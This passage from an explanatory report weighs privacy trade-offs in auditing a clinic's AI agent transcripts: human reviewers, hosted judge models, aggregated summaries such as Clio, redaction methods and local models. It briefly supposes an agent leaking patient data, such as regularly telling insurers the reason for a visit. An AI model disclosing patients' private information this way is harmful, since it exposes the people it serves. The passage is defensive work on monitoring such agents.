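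Users may not expect people to read their conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reports that people were reading ChatGPT users' prompts, some of which contained sensitive personal information, to help improve OpenAI's models. That was not a compliance audit, but a patient may be uncomfortable with a stranger reading their conversation for either purpose.

If another company hosts the judge, each transcript also leaves the clinic a second time, possibly over a route like the ones Dragos tested. The full transcript may reveal more than any single request the agent sent, because it combines the patient's messages, the database results and the final email.

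Copies made for a review can also leak. Together AI had authorised the collection of its samples, which were in a private store. At NEAR AI, the intruder took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 agents on an older system, and logs exposed two customers' access keys. A clinic that exports 2,000 transcripts for an audit should set a deletion date before making the copy, and add the export to its list of places to search for leaks.

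**Aggregated summaries** let people study patterns without reading the conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes one such system, built at Anthropic. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out identifying details. Software then groups similar summaries, and analysts see only descriptions of groups above a minimum size. On synthetic conversations, the system recovered the true mix of topics with 94% accuracy.

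That accuracy concerns common topics, while auditors often look for rare events. If the clinic hid every group with fewer than 50 patients, a leak that affected 12 patients would not appear. Lowering the minimum to 10 might reveal it, but a colleague could recognise someone in a group that small. Summaries are better suited to finding a widespread pattern, such as an agent regularly giving insurers the reason for a visit, and can't replace the search for a single email.

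Restricting who can read the original logs makes it harder to check the reviewers, because a second opinion on a dismissed flag requires a second reader. Giving most reviewers a redacted copy helps, but how much evidence they lose depends on the redaction method. In the experiment by Xu and colleagues, redaction with regular expressions hid every fault from a diagnostic program, while keyed pseudonyms hid none.

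**Local models** keep the transcripts on the organisation's own machines, but they are usually less accurate. At the recall rates in Uppala's test on medical text, OpenAI Privacy Filter running on the clinic's laptop would miss 180 of 1,000 items, while the hosted model GPT-4o would miss 50. A larger model on the clinic's hardware might close much of the gap. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this costs $6,950, and Dragos considers it worthwhile for most teams only for their most sensitive work. A few thousand patient transcripts a quarter may well count as such work.

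The clinic would still need to check that the judge runs locally. Ollama, a program for running open models on one's own computer, also has a cloud mode that sends the text to remote servers. Running the judge on a machine with no internet connection is more reliable than depending on a software setting.
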